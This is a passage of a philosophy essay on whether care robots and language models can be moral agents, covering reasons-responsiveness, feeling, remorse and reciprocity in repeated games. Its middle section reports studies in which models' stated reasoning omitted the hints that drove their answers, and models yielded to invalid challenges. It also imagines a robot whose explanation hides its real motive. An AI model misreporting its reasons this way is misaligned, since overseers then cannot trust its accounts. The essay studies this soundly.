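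Suppose a nurse has promised to visit one resident at four, but she could do slightly more good then by sitting with another. She should probably keep her promise. A robot that cannot make promises has none to keep, so it would be better for it to go where it does more good. But the people who run the care home are still moral agents. If they told the first resident's family that the robot would come at four, they break their own word by letting it go elsewhere. Talbot and his colleagues likewise conclude that it is sometimes wrong to create a robot that behaves as a robot should.

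Two of these three philosophers also made the right-reasons argument, which is in some tension with their position here. Being unable to act for moral reasons counts against a weapon in that argument, but frees a robot from certain moral rules in this one. The two can be compatible if the objection is really to the people who deploy the weapon. A defender would then have to explain what those people do wrong by leaving a killing to something that cannot itself do wrong.

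### Can a machine respond to reasons?

Premise 4 may be false of some machines. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that people who deny that machines can appreciate reasons have an outdated picture of artificial intelligence that neglects machine learning. A system trained on examples does more than follow a programmer's list of rules, but learning from experience does not show that a machine appreciates reasons. Menace, a matchbox device, learned noughts and crosses from experience, and nobody thinks it appreciated reasons.

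Reasons-responsiveness, the capacity to recognise reasons for acting and adjust one's actions to them, requires more than learning. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) divides the moral version into three abilities: the agent must be sensitive to ethical considerations, recognise moral reasons as moral reasons, and control its decisions accordingly. She gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids bumping into people. It detects something morally relevant, but only by accident, since it avoids people and table legs in the same way.

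None of the three abilities obviously requires a human brain. Semler argues that existing systems fall well short of them but that future ones could be moral agents. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also deny that current systems are genuine agents, partly because people set their objectives, but do not rule out a limited moral agency without consciousness. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack many of the mental capacities that human moral decisions depend on, such as empathy, though whether a moral agent needs feelings is a separate dispute.

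Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, objects on mathematical grounds. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. Passamonti infers that a machine which learns its moral principles from data cannot be guaranteed to reach a decision, and so is not a moral agent. This standard is too strict, since nurses also sometimes fail to reach a decision. An engineer can also give the robot a time limit and a default, such as calling a human.

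Semler discusses Patrick Butlin's 2021 argument that a machine can act for reasons, in a minimal sense, even if it has no beliefs or desires. Some systems that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward also learn what is likely to happen after each possible action. Such a system can compare sequences of actions several steps ahead and pick the most rewarding. Butlin argues that the facts it uses in this comparison are its reasons. If he is right, premise 3 requires too much. But these reasons are relative to the system's goal. A robot that visited residents because visits earned it points would act for a reason in Butlin's sense, and it would be the same kind of reason as the shopkeeper's.

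### Hooker's explicable robot

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, rejects the idea that responding to reasons depends on some special inner process. He defines an action as behaviour that can be explained both mechanically, in terms of nerves or circuits, and by the reasons the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite has only a mechanical explanation, so it is not an action.

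Hooker imagines a household robot that neglects the dishes. When its owner asks why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it has a rustproof coating. Hooker thinks that if the owner can routinely have exchanges like this with the robot, it is rational for her to regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

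But the rust might be an excuse. The owner could test this by having the joints coated. If the robot then washes up, she has some evidence that rust was its reason. If it says instead that the plates are too slippery, she should start to doubt it. Hooker could accept this test, since he requires that it be reasonable to attribute the reasons to the robot. But elsewhere he suggests that engineers might get a neural network to "concoct reasons for its output" and then check whether the reasons are ethical. A reason made up afterwards did not produce the output. The shopkeeper could also make up a noble reason for his prices, and it would pass any ethical test.

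Hooker's theory is also awkward as an account of moral agency because it denies that unethical behaviour is action, while a moral agent's actions can be wrong as well as right. He reaches this conclusion by arguing that unethical reasons are incoherent and so cannot explain behaviour. For example, someone who lies whenever it is convenient relies on being believed, but nobody would believe such lies if everyone told them. On this view, a nurse who lies to a resident to save herself trouble has not acted. Hooker's point about explanation can survive without this conclusion, provided that the reasons the machine gives are the ones that moved it.

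### Tracking reasons or tracking words

Developers of systems such as ChatGPT first train a language model on text, then have people rank its answers and train it further to produce answers that people would rank highly. Semler argues that a model trained this way acts, at best, in accordance with moral reasons. She compares it to a man who holds back a sexist joke only because the women in the room would stop talking to him. If the people ranking the answers had preferred sexist ones, the model would have produced those instead.

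That is probably true, but it does not settle what the trained model responds to now. Suppose the shopkeeper's father punished him as a boy for short-changing people. With a different father he might have become a cheat, but he may now be honest because his customers are entitled to it. Semler replies that children learn to reflect critically on the principles they grew up with, and she doubts that training on rankings could give a model that ability. This is a claim about what models can do, so it can be tested.

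To test the shopkeeper's motives, one would look for a customer he could safely cheat, such as a hurried tourist who does not know the coins. The equivalent for a machine is a case in which a moral reason is present without its usual cues, or the cues are present without the reason. A care robot trained on incident reports might have learned to react to the word "fallen". It would then ignore a resident who says she has been on the carpet since breakfast and can't get up, but rush to one who says she has fallen out with her sister. A robot that got such cases right in unfamiliar wording would be tracking something much closer to the need for help. If nobody could devise a case in which it followed the words and missed the need, there would be little reason to claim that it tracked only words.

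A machine that does the right thing might still be responding to approval rather than to moral reasons. Semler reports a 2023 experiment in which Wang, Yue and Sun had language models answer difficult questions and then challenged the correct answers. The models often switched to a wrong answer, even when the challenge was invalid. A person who did this under mild pressure was probably not relying firmly, if at all, on the reasons she gave. In the same year, Microsoft researchers found that GPT-4 performed at what they described as graduate-student level on a test of identifying which considerations matter most in a moral dilemma. Semler points out that a model can name a consideration without having used it to reach its answer.

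In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasons a model states are the ones that drive its output. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong. Their step-by-step explanations justified the choice on other grounds and almost never mentioned the pattern.

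Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar experiment in 2025 with models trained to reason at length before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent.

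These results show that the stated reasons were often incomplete, but they do not show that the reasons had no influence. Newer models may do better or worse. The results also distinguish machines from people less sharply than one might expect, because people can misstate their reasons too. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right but explained their choice by the quality of the stockings, without mentioning position. If giving a false account of one's own reasons ruled out moral agency, these shoppers would not be moral agents either.

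Most of these experiments used factual questions, but a care home could adapt the method. Suppose two residents call at once, and the robot's records show that one resident's family often complains. The robot goes to her first and explains that she sounded more distressed. The home could replay the situation without the record of complaints. If the robot now goes to the other resident first, its original explanation left out the complaints that decided its choice, and its motive looks rather like the shopkeeper's.

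Suppose instead that the robot passes. It goes to whoever needs it more, with or without the complaints, and its explanations hold up when the home alters the facts they mention. We would then have good reason to think that it responds to moral reasons, and to doubt premise 4 of the right-reasons argument. But the resident's distress could be the robot's reason for going to her without giving her any authority to demand that it come, or to hold it to account if it did not.

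The debate about autonomous weapons has moved in a similar direction. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins base their objection to these weapons on a "martial contract" between human combatants. Under this contract, soldiers give up their usual protection from attack by one another, but not from attack by machines. A weapon could select its targets for excellent reasons and still not be a party to the contract.

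## Whether a moral agent must be able to feel

A care robot could find the resident on the floor, respond to her distress, and give honest reasons for what it did, all without feeling anything. Many philosophers think this lack of feeling alone would stop it from being a moral agent. If they are right, we can rule out such a robot without settling whether it can have obligations to others or be owed them.

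### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. It complains about the cold without feeling cold and cries at sad films without feeling sad. Philosophers use zombies to argue against physicalism, the theory that everything is physical. If a perfect physical copy of a person could lack experience, experience must be more than the physical body.

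Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, asks whether such a being could be a moral agent. Her moral zombie gives to charity, insults people and apologises just as people do, but it never feels pain, pleasure, empathy or guilt. Her argument comes to this:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons and to answer to others for what it does.
2. Both of these require understanding what it means to hurt or benefit someone.
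3. Only a being that can feel pain and pleasure can understand this.
4. Moral zombies feel nothing, and neither do algorithms.
5. So neither moral zombies nor algorithms are moral agents.

Véliz uses "algorithms" to include robots and artificial intelligence generally. She calls them functional moral zombies because they match people only in certain tasks, such as choosing between job applicants. If she is right, no machine could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so the top two of Moor's four grades are a single grade.

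The argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason the woman gave if it has never felt pain. Véliz thinks people imagine what an act would do to someone, flinch or feel pleased at the thought, and are motivated accordingly. She follows David Hume, who held that belief alone moves nobody to act morally. In a machine that felt nothing, "values" would at most be items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights.

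She does not require a moral agent to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, because a general sense of what pain and pleasure are like is enough.

But some people are born unable to feel physical pain. If one of them stood on the woman's foot and moved when she complained, nobody would doubt that he moved because it hurt her. Véliz could reply that this man has felt fear and disappointment, and can work out from those experiences that pain is bad. That is reasonable, but it means he needs only some bad experience, not experience of the harm in question. It is less obvious why having been disappointed would help someone understand the pain of a crushed toe.

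Premise 4 is plausible for the care robot, though hard to prove. Véliz admits that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she cannot prove the same of rocks either, and she puts the burden of proof on those who think that algorithms do feel. Behaviour alone is not enough to meet that burden. Sharkey (2025), in *Could a robot feel pain?*, distinguishes pain from nociception, a reflex response to an unpleasant stimulus. A robot that pulled its arm away from a hot radiator would show something like the reflex, but the resident would have to infer any pain, as she does with other people. If robots came to feel, Véliz's argument would no longer exclude them from moral agency.

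Véliz also argues that a machine without feelings will follow stand-ins for moral reasons and sometimes go wrong. A programmer who wants a robot to avoid making people suffer might instruct it to avoid making them cry, but the robot would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the next unforeseen case would need another. Engineers should take this problem seriously, but it does not support premise 3. By definition, a moral zombie behaves exactly as people do, so it would vaccinate the child. If a real machine confuses tears with suffering, engineers can discover this without knowing whether it feels anything, just as they can with a robot that reacts to the word "fallen".

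### Building an agent without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except consciousness, and asks whether the robot would lack anything a moral agent needs. She uses "consciousness" to mean experience of any kind, including the experience of seeing a square. If she is right that a moral agent needs no consciousness, it does not need to feel pain or pleasure either. The robot's information would still have to be available to its memory and reasoning, as it is in a philosophical zombie.

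She considers four capacities: intentional action, possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

On the standard theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Semler points out that people have many beliefs without feeling anything, such as the belief that Switzerland is a country. They can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without any sensation of wanting it. Véliz would object to the point about desire, because she thinks a being without fear or hope cannot endorse a goal, so its goals are not its own. She quotes the philosopher David Shoemaker's remark that without emotion "all options are on an equal footing". A satnav feels nothing and still ranks one route above another, so the remark is not literally true of machines. But Véliz thinks machines lack caring, and a satnav does not care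 whether the driver arrives.

The dispute over moral concepts is mainly about pain. An observer who has never felt pain can learn that people want it to stop, that it changes how they act, and that it is bad to cause it. Semler argues that a robot that knew all this would know enough to recognise its obligations and meet them, even without knowing what pain feels like. She compares it to a blind person, who can have the concept of red without having seen it. Véliz would probably say that the robot still doesn't know how pain feels, and that this is the one fact that explains why the others matter.

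Véliz holds that an agent must "feel the pull of reason" to act for moral reasons. Semler describes a robot that helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right. She counts this as acting for a moral reason. People also act without feeling the pull, or against it. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel only irritation with a lonely resident and still sit with her because the resident needs company. But the nurse has presumably been lonely herself, and Véliz could say that she is drawing on that experience.

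Véliz adds that people cannot persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it differently. This claim is outdated, because a language model can now change its answer when a user argues with it. However, the experiments with invalid challenges showed that bad arguments can change its answer too.

The two philosophers disagree most sharply about understanding. Semler takes her account from Alison Hills, who holds that understanding why an act is wrong consists of several abilities, including following someone else's explanation, giving one in your own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. None of these abilities seems to require feeling. Semler also doubts that experience helps as much as people suppose. Having been sad does not make someone understand depression, and a depressed friend might resent being told that it does. Most people have no idea what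 it is like to be an octopus but can understand why it is wrong to make one suffer.

Semler acknowledges that all the people in these examples are conscious. They lack a particular experience, whereas her robot has no experiences at all. She accepts that her case is partly speculative, since no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. But she thinks her opponents still have to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why a slight acquaintance with pain should help an agent understand morality as a whole.

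One answer to the first question is that the robot has to take it on trust that pain is bad. If its makers had told it that pain was harmless, nothing that happened to the robot itself would have contradicted them, whereas a child told the same thing would learn otherwise the first time she fell over. This difference is real, but it concerns how they learn. The robot could still correct its makers' mistake by noticing how much people will give up to avoid pain. The second question is harder. Many wrongs, such as breaking a promise to someone who never finds out, need not hurt anybody, and it is unclear how having felt pain would help an agent understand them.

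Semler's argument therefore seems stronger than Véliz's on whether the robot could choose well, because Véliz has not identified a moral decision that it would have to get wrong. Semler has not shown, however, that anyone can build such a robot.

### Psychopaths as a test case

People who lack some of the usual moral feelings might provide better evidence than imaginary robots. Psychopathy, for example, is a personality disorder that involves a lack of remorse and empathy, often with antisocial behaviour. Coeckelbergh called robots that merely follow rules "psychopathic" because they lack these feelings too.

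Véliz uses psychopaths to answer the objection that machines only need more intelligence to become moral agents. Psychopaths are as intelligent as other people and can discuss moral arguments, but she thinks they are not full moral agents because they do not appreciate moral reasons as moral reasons. They do feel pleasure and pain, so on her view sentience is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency. She also mentions evidence that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous.

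Whether psychopaths fail to appreciate morality is partly an empirical question, and psychologists have approached it through the difference between moral and conventional rules. *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attributes philosophers' interest in this difference to the work of the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators. The test is to ask whether an act would still be wrong if someone in authority allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class is fine if the teacher permits it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says.

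In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test of this kind to patients in psychiatric hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that they were legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder. They had difficulty telling the two kinds of rule apart. In *Psychopaths and blame*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2014) writes that the sample was small and that the patients tended to say no transgression was acceptable, whoever allowed it. The usual explanation is that people who do not feel for a victim cannot see the victim's suffering as a reason in itself.

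That explanation doesn't fit the results well. We would expect someone who saw no special reason against hitting to treat it like talking in class, as something a teacher could permit. Blair's patients instead treated talking in class like hitting. They may have been confused about the distinction, but people detained in a hospital also have an obvious motive to condemn everything.

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) compared 109 offenders in prison, who had varying degrees of psychopathy, with healthy people outside prison. They tried to remove the influence of participants' desire to look good by requiring a forced choice about each act, which made it harder to condemn them all. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, as did factors unrelated to psychopathy,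 such as IQ. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

The 2012 findings undermine Blair's result without establishing the opposite. If some components of psychopathy affected performance, psychopaths' moral knowledge may not be entirely normal. A participant could also sort the acts correctly by remembering which ones other people call immoral. Véliz says psychopaths can report what others think right and wrong but have no moral convictions of their own, so she could accept these findings without changing her view.

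*High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports a study in which 102 students read moral dilemmas and said both whether an act was acceptable and whether they would do it. Those with more psychopathic traits, especially weaker emotional responses, were more willing to choose acts with better overall results. Their judgements of what was acceptable did not differ in the same way. The dilemmas were hypothetical, and probably few if any of the students were psychopaths, but the result suggests that feelings affect what people are willing to do more than what they believe is right.

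Feelings may still help people notice some wrongs. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* examined judgements about physically hurting people and causing them emotional distress separately, and found that psychopathy did affect judgements about distress. The researchers think standard dilemmas miss this because they test abstract principles. A care robot might have a similar weakness. It could be excellent at dealing with falls but not realise that discussing a resident's incontinence in front of visitors had humiliated her. Its designers would want to test for that whether or not they thought the robot was a moral agent.

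Psychopaths are also a poor model for machines because their motives may differ. A psychopath may steal, knowing that it is wrong, because he wants the money and does not care about the owner. A robot without feelings need not want money, or anything else for itself. Semler suggests that such an agent might even have more desires about other people than about itself, since it would not enjoy satisfying the selfish ones. "Psychopathic" is therefore misleading for a robot that follows rules without emotion, and the danger depends much more on what its makers have trained or programmed it to pursue than on its lack of feeling.

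The experimental results are also hard to apply to machines. A language model has probably been trained on text that discusses this test, so it could distinguish moral rules from conventional ones by repeating what it had read. Its answers would therefore be weaker evidence than the same answers from a three-year-old.

Evidence about psychopaths cannot settle the dispute between Véliz and Semler either. If psychopaths do understand morality, that shows only that people can understand it with less feeling than usual, not without any. If they do not, the cause may be their difficulty governing themselves rationally rather than their reduced feeling. Semler points out this difficulty in reply to Elisa Aaltola, who argues that moral agency requires affective empathy, which means sharing other people's feelings as well as recognising them. Psychopaths recognise feelings but share few of them.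 Semler thinks they may simply be bad moral agents who know what they ought to do but lack the motivation to do it.

### Remorse

Robert Sparrow thinks this discussion concentrates too much on what an agent knows. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) imagines a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, his father will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam asks an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it recommends, and sleeps soundly.

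Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out the interest on a mortgage. Brian has done nothing foolish, because it makes no difference who does the sum. But Adam's decision is his own in a way that Brian's calculation is not. If Adam later believes he was wrong to let his father die, he will feel remorse for what he himself did, and it will not comfort him that the app he consulted gave good advice. Sparrow takes this idea from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who argues that moral problems are always problems for a particular person.

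Adam's mistake does not by itself show that machines cannot have moral problems of their own. A friend who made the decision for Adam would also have made a decision that was not hers to make, even though she is a moral agent. Sparrow also claims that a decision is never *for* a machine in the required sense, because it makes no sense to suppose that a machine feels remorse. For it to make sense, people would have to be able to imagine guilt ruining the machine's life or forgiveness changing it, and to pity the machine for having become a wrongdoer.

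Sparrow adds that people can tell real remorse from pretence only in beings with expressive faces and bodies, since a machine's output cannot remove doubt about what lies behind it. This seems too strong. A paralysed man who can only blink may feel terrible remorse and spell it out one letter at a time. Sparrow could reply that we know what sort of life the man has had and what a wrong would mean in it. But that reply relies on our knowledge of his life and hardly at all on his face.

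This is the more persuasive part of Sparrow's case. A nurse who left the resident lying on the floor might lose sleep over it, dread their next meeting, and be relieved when the resident forgave her. When the robot does the same thing, it apologises and an engineer adjusts its schedule. If it feels nothing, none of this makes its existence better or worse, and it is hard to see what forgiveness would relieve it of.

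The nurse who faked her apologies probably felt no remorse, yet she still owed the residents her visits. Sparrow can allow for her, because he requires only that we can make sense of such a being feeling remorse, and we can make sense of the idea that she might one day be ashamed. But his account does not explain why an obligation should depend on the possibility of remorse. Semler imagines a zombie that has injured someone, knows that it did wrong, can explain why, and offers compensation. She sees no reason to deny that the zombie is responsible merely because it does not know what being hurt is like.

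Even so, the injured person could not do everything to the zombie that she could do to a human being. Véliz points out that locking a robot in a cell would only look like punishment, because a being that values nothing loses nothing by it. Semler accepts that praise would be out of place if its purpose was to make the agent happy. She also does not expect to convince those who, like Strawson, explain responsibility through emotions. Her robot might still change its behaviour when people blamed it, much as a company can without having feelings, but that would not mean it felt guilty.

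The robot's lack of feelings also affects what others could owe it. Formosa and colleagues hold that only conscious beings can be moral patients, so the artificial moral agents they think may be possible would have duties to others but be owed nothing, like Torrance's robot soldiers. Semler's view allows the same result. Véliz, by contrast, assumes that every moral agent is also a moral patient, as premise 1 of the central argument requires. If Formosa and colleagues are right, the resident might have a genuine grievance against a robot that forgot her, but the robot could never have one against her, even if she blamed it for a fall it had done everything to prevent.

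## What reciprocity means

Premise 1 of the central argument requires a moral agent to be capable of reciprocal relations, but people use "reciprocal" for several different things. Suppose two neighbours lend each other tools. They return each other's favours, and both benefit. If one has promised to bring back a ladder by Saturday and the other to feed a cat, each also owes the other something and can complain if the promise is broken. Between neighbours these features usually occur together, so people use one word for all of them, but a machine might have some without the others.

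### Returning like for like

Behavioural reciprocity is returning benefit for benefit and harm for harm, whatever lies behind it. A few lines of code can do it.

The standard setting for studying reciprocity is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. In a single round, a player always gets more points by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors each get fewer points than two cooperators.

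When the players meet repeatedly, a program can make cooperation worthwhile by playing tit-for-tat. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did last. Suppose a selfish player faces this program, and after each round there is a chance *w* of another. The program remembers only her last move, so she is only ever in one of two situations: it is about to cooperate, or it is about to defect. Whatever is best for her in a situation is best every time it comes up. That leaves three ways of playing to compare:

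- **Always cooperate.** She gets 3 in every round, which adds up on average to 3/(1 − *w*).
- **Always defect.** She gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).
- **Alternate, starting with a defection.** She gets 5, then 0 while the program punishes her, then 5 again, and so on, or 5/(1 − *w*²).

Cooperating is at least as good as always defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, so *w* must be at least 1/2. It is at least as good as alternating if 3(1 + *w*) ≥ 5, so *w* must be at least 2/3. Steady cooperation is therefore a best reply to tit-for-tat when the chance of another round is 2/3 or more. At 2/3, the game lasts three rounds on average. Cooperating and alternating then both earn an average of 9 points, and always defecting earns 7.

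The program gives a selfish person a reason to behave well, but it owes her nothing. If a bug made it defect in round six, she would lose points and might report the bug, but the program would not have let her down as a friend would. She would not wrong the program by defecting either.

### How language models play

Language models aren't programmed with a strategy such as tit-for-tat, so researchers have had to test how they play. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. One of its partners defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with that partner again, whereas tit-for-tat would have defected once and then cooperated. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it started to cooperate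 again.

GPT-4's grudge was defensible, because both players knew that the game had ten rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so a selfish player will defect then. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't secure cooperation in the tenth, so a selfish player will defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. But GPT-4 was probably not reasoning this way, because it did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue.

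Some later models do respond to that chance. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and told the models how likely each match was to end after every round. The table sets the models' rates of cooperation beside the average points that each way of playing would earn against tit-for-tat. (The points ignore a limit of thirty rounds, which few matches reached.)

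| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 | 85% | 88% |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 11.4 | 77% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

The models met many kinds of opponent, including one that moved at random, so the two-thirds bound does not determine how often they should have cooperated. Still, when the chance of another round fell well below the bound, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o mini cooperated more than ever. The tournament gave high-scoring players more copies in the next phase, and GPT-4o mini died out in those short matches.

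Models also differ in how much they respond to their partners. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured how often 25 models cooperated just after a partner had cooperated and just after it had defected. Tit-for-tat would score 100 and 0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, with 93 and 4.5. GPT-5 Nano scored 2 and 1, so it almost always defected, whatever its partner had done. Llama 3.3 70B scored 14 and 22, so it cooperated slightly more often after a partner had defected. The most advanced models played each opponent only once per game, so their percentages are rough.

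De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, paired the newer models Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 with scripted partners for twenty rounds. On average, the models cooperated 91 per cent of the time with partners that rewarded cooperation and were lenient about defection, and 18 per cent of the time with partners designed to exploit them. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

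Fear of retaliation cannot explain cooperation in the last round of a game. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57 per cent of last rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar experiments. He suggests that the model may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, or that it may not be inclined to reason backwards from the end of the game.

The models' explanations are only limited evidence of why they cooperate. In one game that de Melo and colleagues report, Claude exploited its partner and then cooperated, explaining that this "signals remorse". Cooperating was sensible whether or not Claude felt remorse, so the move and its explanation don't establish that it did.

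Some of this play may also be recall, since the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat appear in many textbooks. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with the payoffs flipped. GPT-4o, which had always cooperated in the ordinary game, defected 70 per cent of the time if it answered at once, but only 35 per cent if it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have led it back to the familiar game and the usual advice. Newer models may respond better to the actual payoffs. De Melo and colleagues also used a game in which cooperation is the best choice whatever the other player does. Models from the previous generation cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time, often because they were trying to match their partners, while the newer ones always cooperated.

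In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied a small reasoning model whose internal workings can be inspected. They interrupted its reasoning after every sentence to check how it classified its partner. When it identified tit-for-tat, it tended to cooperate. But in almost half of those rounds its final classification was wrong, and as mutual defections accumulated it increasingly classified its partner as one that always defects. It was much better at identifying a partner that cooperated unconditionally, which it then exploited. In one such game, both players cooperated for seven rounds, then the model defected in the remaining twenty-three.

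This was excellent play by the rules of the game, but a carer who behaved the same way on a ward would be considerate only to residents who could make trouble.

### Mutual advantage

Returning like for like may benefit no one. Two families in a blood feud may repay killing with killing for generations, though both would be better off if they stopped. A relation is mutually advantageous when each party does better if both restrain themselves than if neither does. One tradition in philosophy bases justice, or even all of morality, on such relations.

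In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that without a government everyone has a right to everything, including other people's bodies, and that the result is war. He concluded that it is rational for each person to give up as much of this right as others will. Hobbes denied that people could make such an agreement with animals, because animals do not understand speech and so cannot accept or transfer a right. A language model, unlike an animal, can at least produce words of acceptance.

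In his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that rules of property are useful only where goods are neither plentiful nor desperately short, and where people are only moderately generous. Philosophers now call these conditions the circumstances of justice. Hume also imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?* (Brand and Nannini, 2023) describes Hume's moral duties as social contracts based on power relations. Power does decide who can claim justice in his example, but the description is too simple, because Hume argued against basing obligation on a contract and expected the strong to be kind.

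David Gauthier gave the most developed modern version in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He held that moral constraints are those that self-interested people would rationally agree to, because each gains from the others' restraint. The difficulty is explaining why anyone should keep the agreement when they would gain by cheating. Tit-for-tat relies on future rounds, but Gauthier wanted an answer that would also work for people who meet only once.

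His answer was that people are better off being "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate too, even if they could gain by cheating. If people can often tell who is like this, constrained maximisers will get chances to cooperate that cheats will not. With the same payoffs, suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are cheats. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and then get 3 points each. When a cheat meets a constrained maximiser, the cheat fools her with probability *q* and then gets 5 while she gets nothing. In all other cases both defect and get 1 each. On average, a constrained maximiser then scores 1 + *p* − *q*/2 and a cheat scores 1 + 2*q*, so constrained maximisers do better if *p* is more than two and a half times *q*.

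The obvious objection is that an agent would gain even more by only appearing to be a constrained maximiser. Gauthier thought people's dispositions were too easy to detect for this to work reliably. Machines' dispositions could be easier to detect than people's, if anyone could inspect and understand the program, or much harder, if their makers had trained them to seem trustworthy.

A more serious problem is that a morality consisting of restraints from which everyone gains does not protect those whose restraint benefits nobody. Gauthier accepted that such a morality excludes animals and people with severe disabilities from birth. It also seems to exclude a resident with advanced dementia, who can neither help the staff nor harm them.

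A defender of Gauthier could say that anyone may develop dementia, so working people would agree to a scheme that looks after them if they do. That covers a resident who once worked, but not someone whose disability has always prevented them from working. The defender could add that most residents have relatives who care what happens to them and pay the fees. But then the staff owe good treatment to the relative who pays, not to the resident. This leaves less protection for residents without family, who most need the staff to owe something to them directly.

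The care robot's place in a scheme of mutual advantage depends on whether anything can be good or bad for it. If not, it gains nothing when the residents refrain from kicking it, although its owner does. Similarly, a program's score in the prisoner's dilemma may rise from 1 to 3, but a higher score is an advantage only to something that has a stake in it. A machine could have a place in the scheme if it had goals of its own and enough power to help or obstruct people in pursuing theirs. Proposals to give machines contract rights rest on roughly this idea. A theory of mutual advantage might therefore protect a powerful machine that felt nothing while leaving out a woman lying on the floor, which is a good reason to doubt that mutual advantage is why people owe things to one another.

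It does not seem sufficient either. Small cleaner fish eat the parasites on larger fish, which could swallow the cleaners but mostly don't. Both sides benefit, and neither has any obligation to the other.

### Mutual obligation

In a relation of mutual obligation, each party has duties to the other and claims against it. A duty to someone always comes with a claim held by that person, and Brand and Nannini, following an earlier writer, treat the two as one relation described from each party's side. For example, the care robot owes the resident a visit at four if and only if she has a claim against it to be visited then.

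This pairing of duty and claim involves only one obligation, the robot's to the resident. Reciprocity requires a second obligation in the other direction, and the resident's claim to a visit doesn't imply that she owes the robot anything. Parents likewise have duties to a newborn baby who has none to them.

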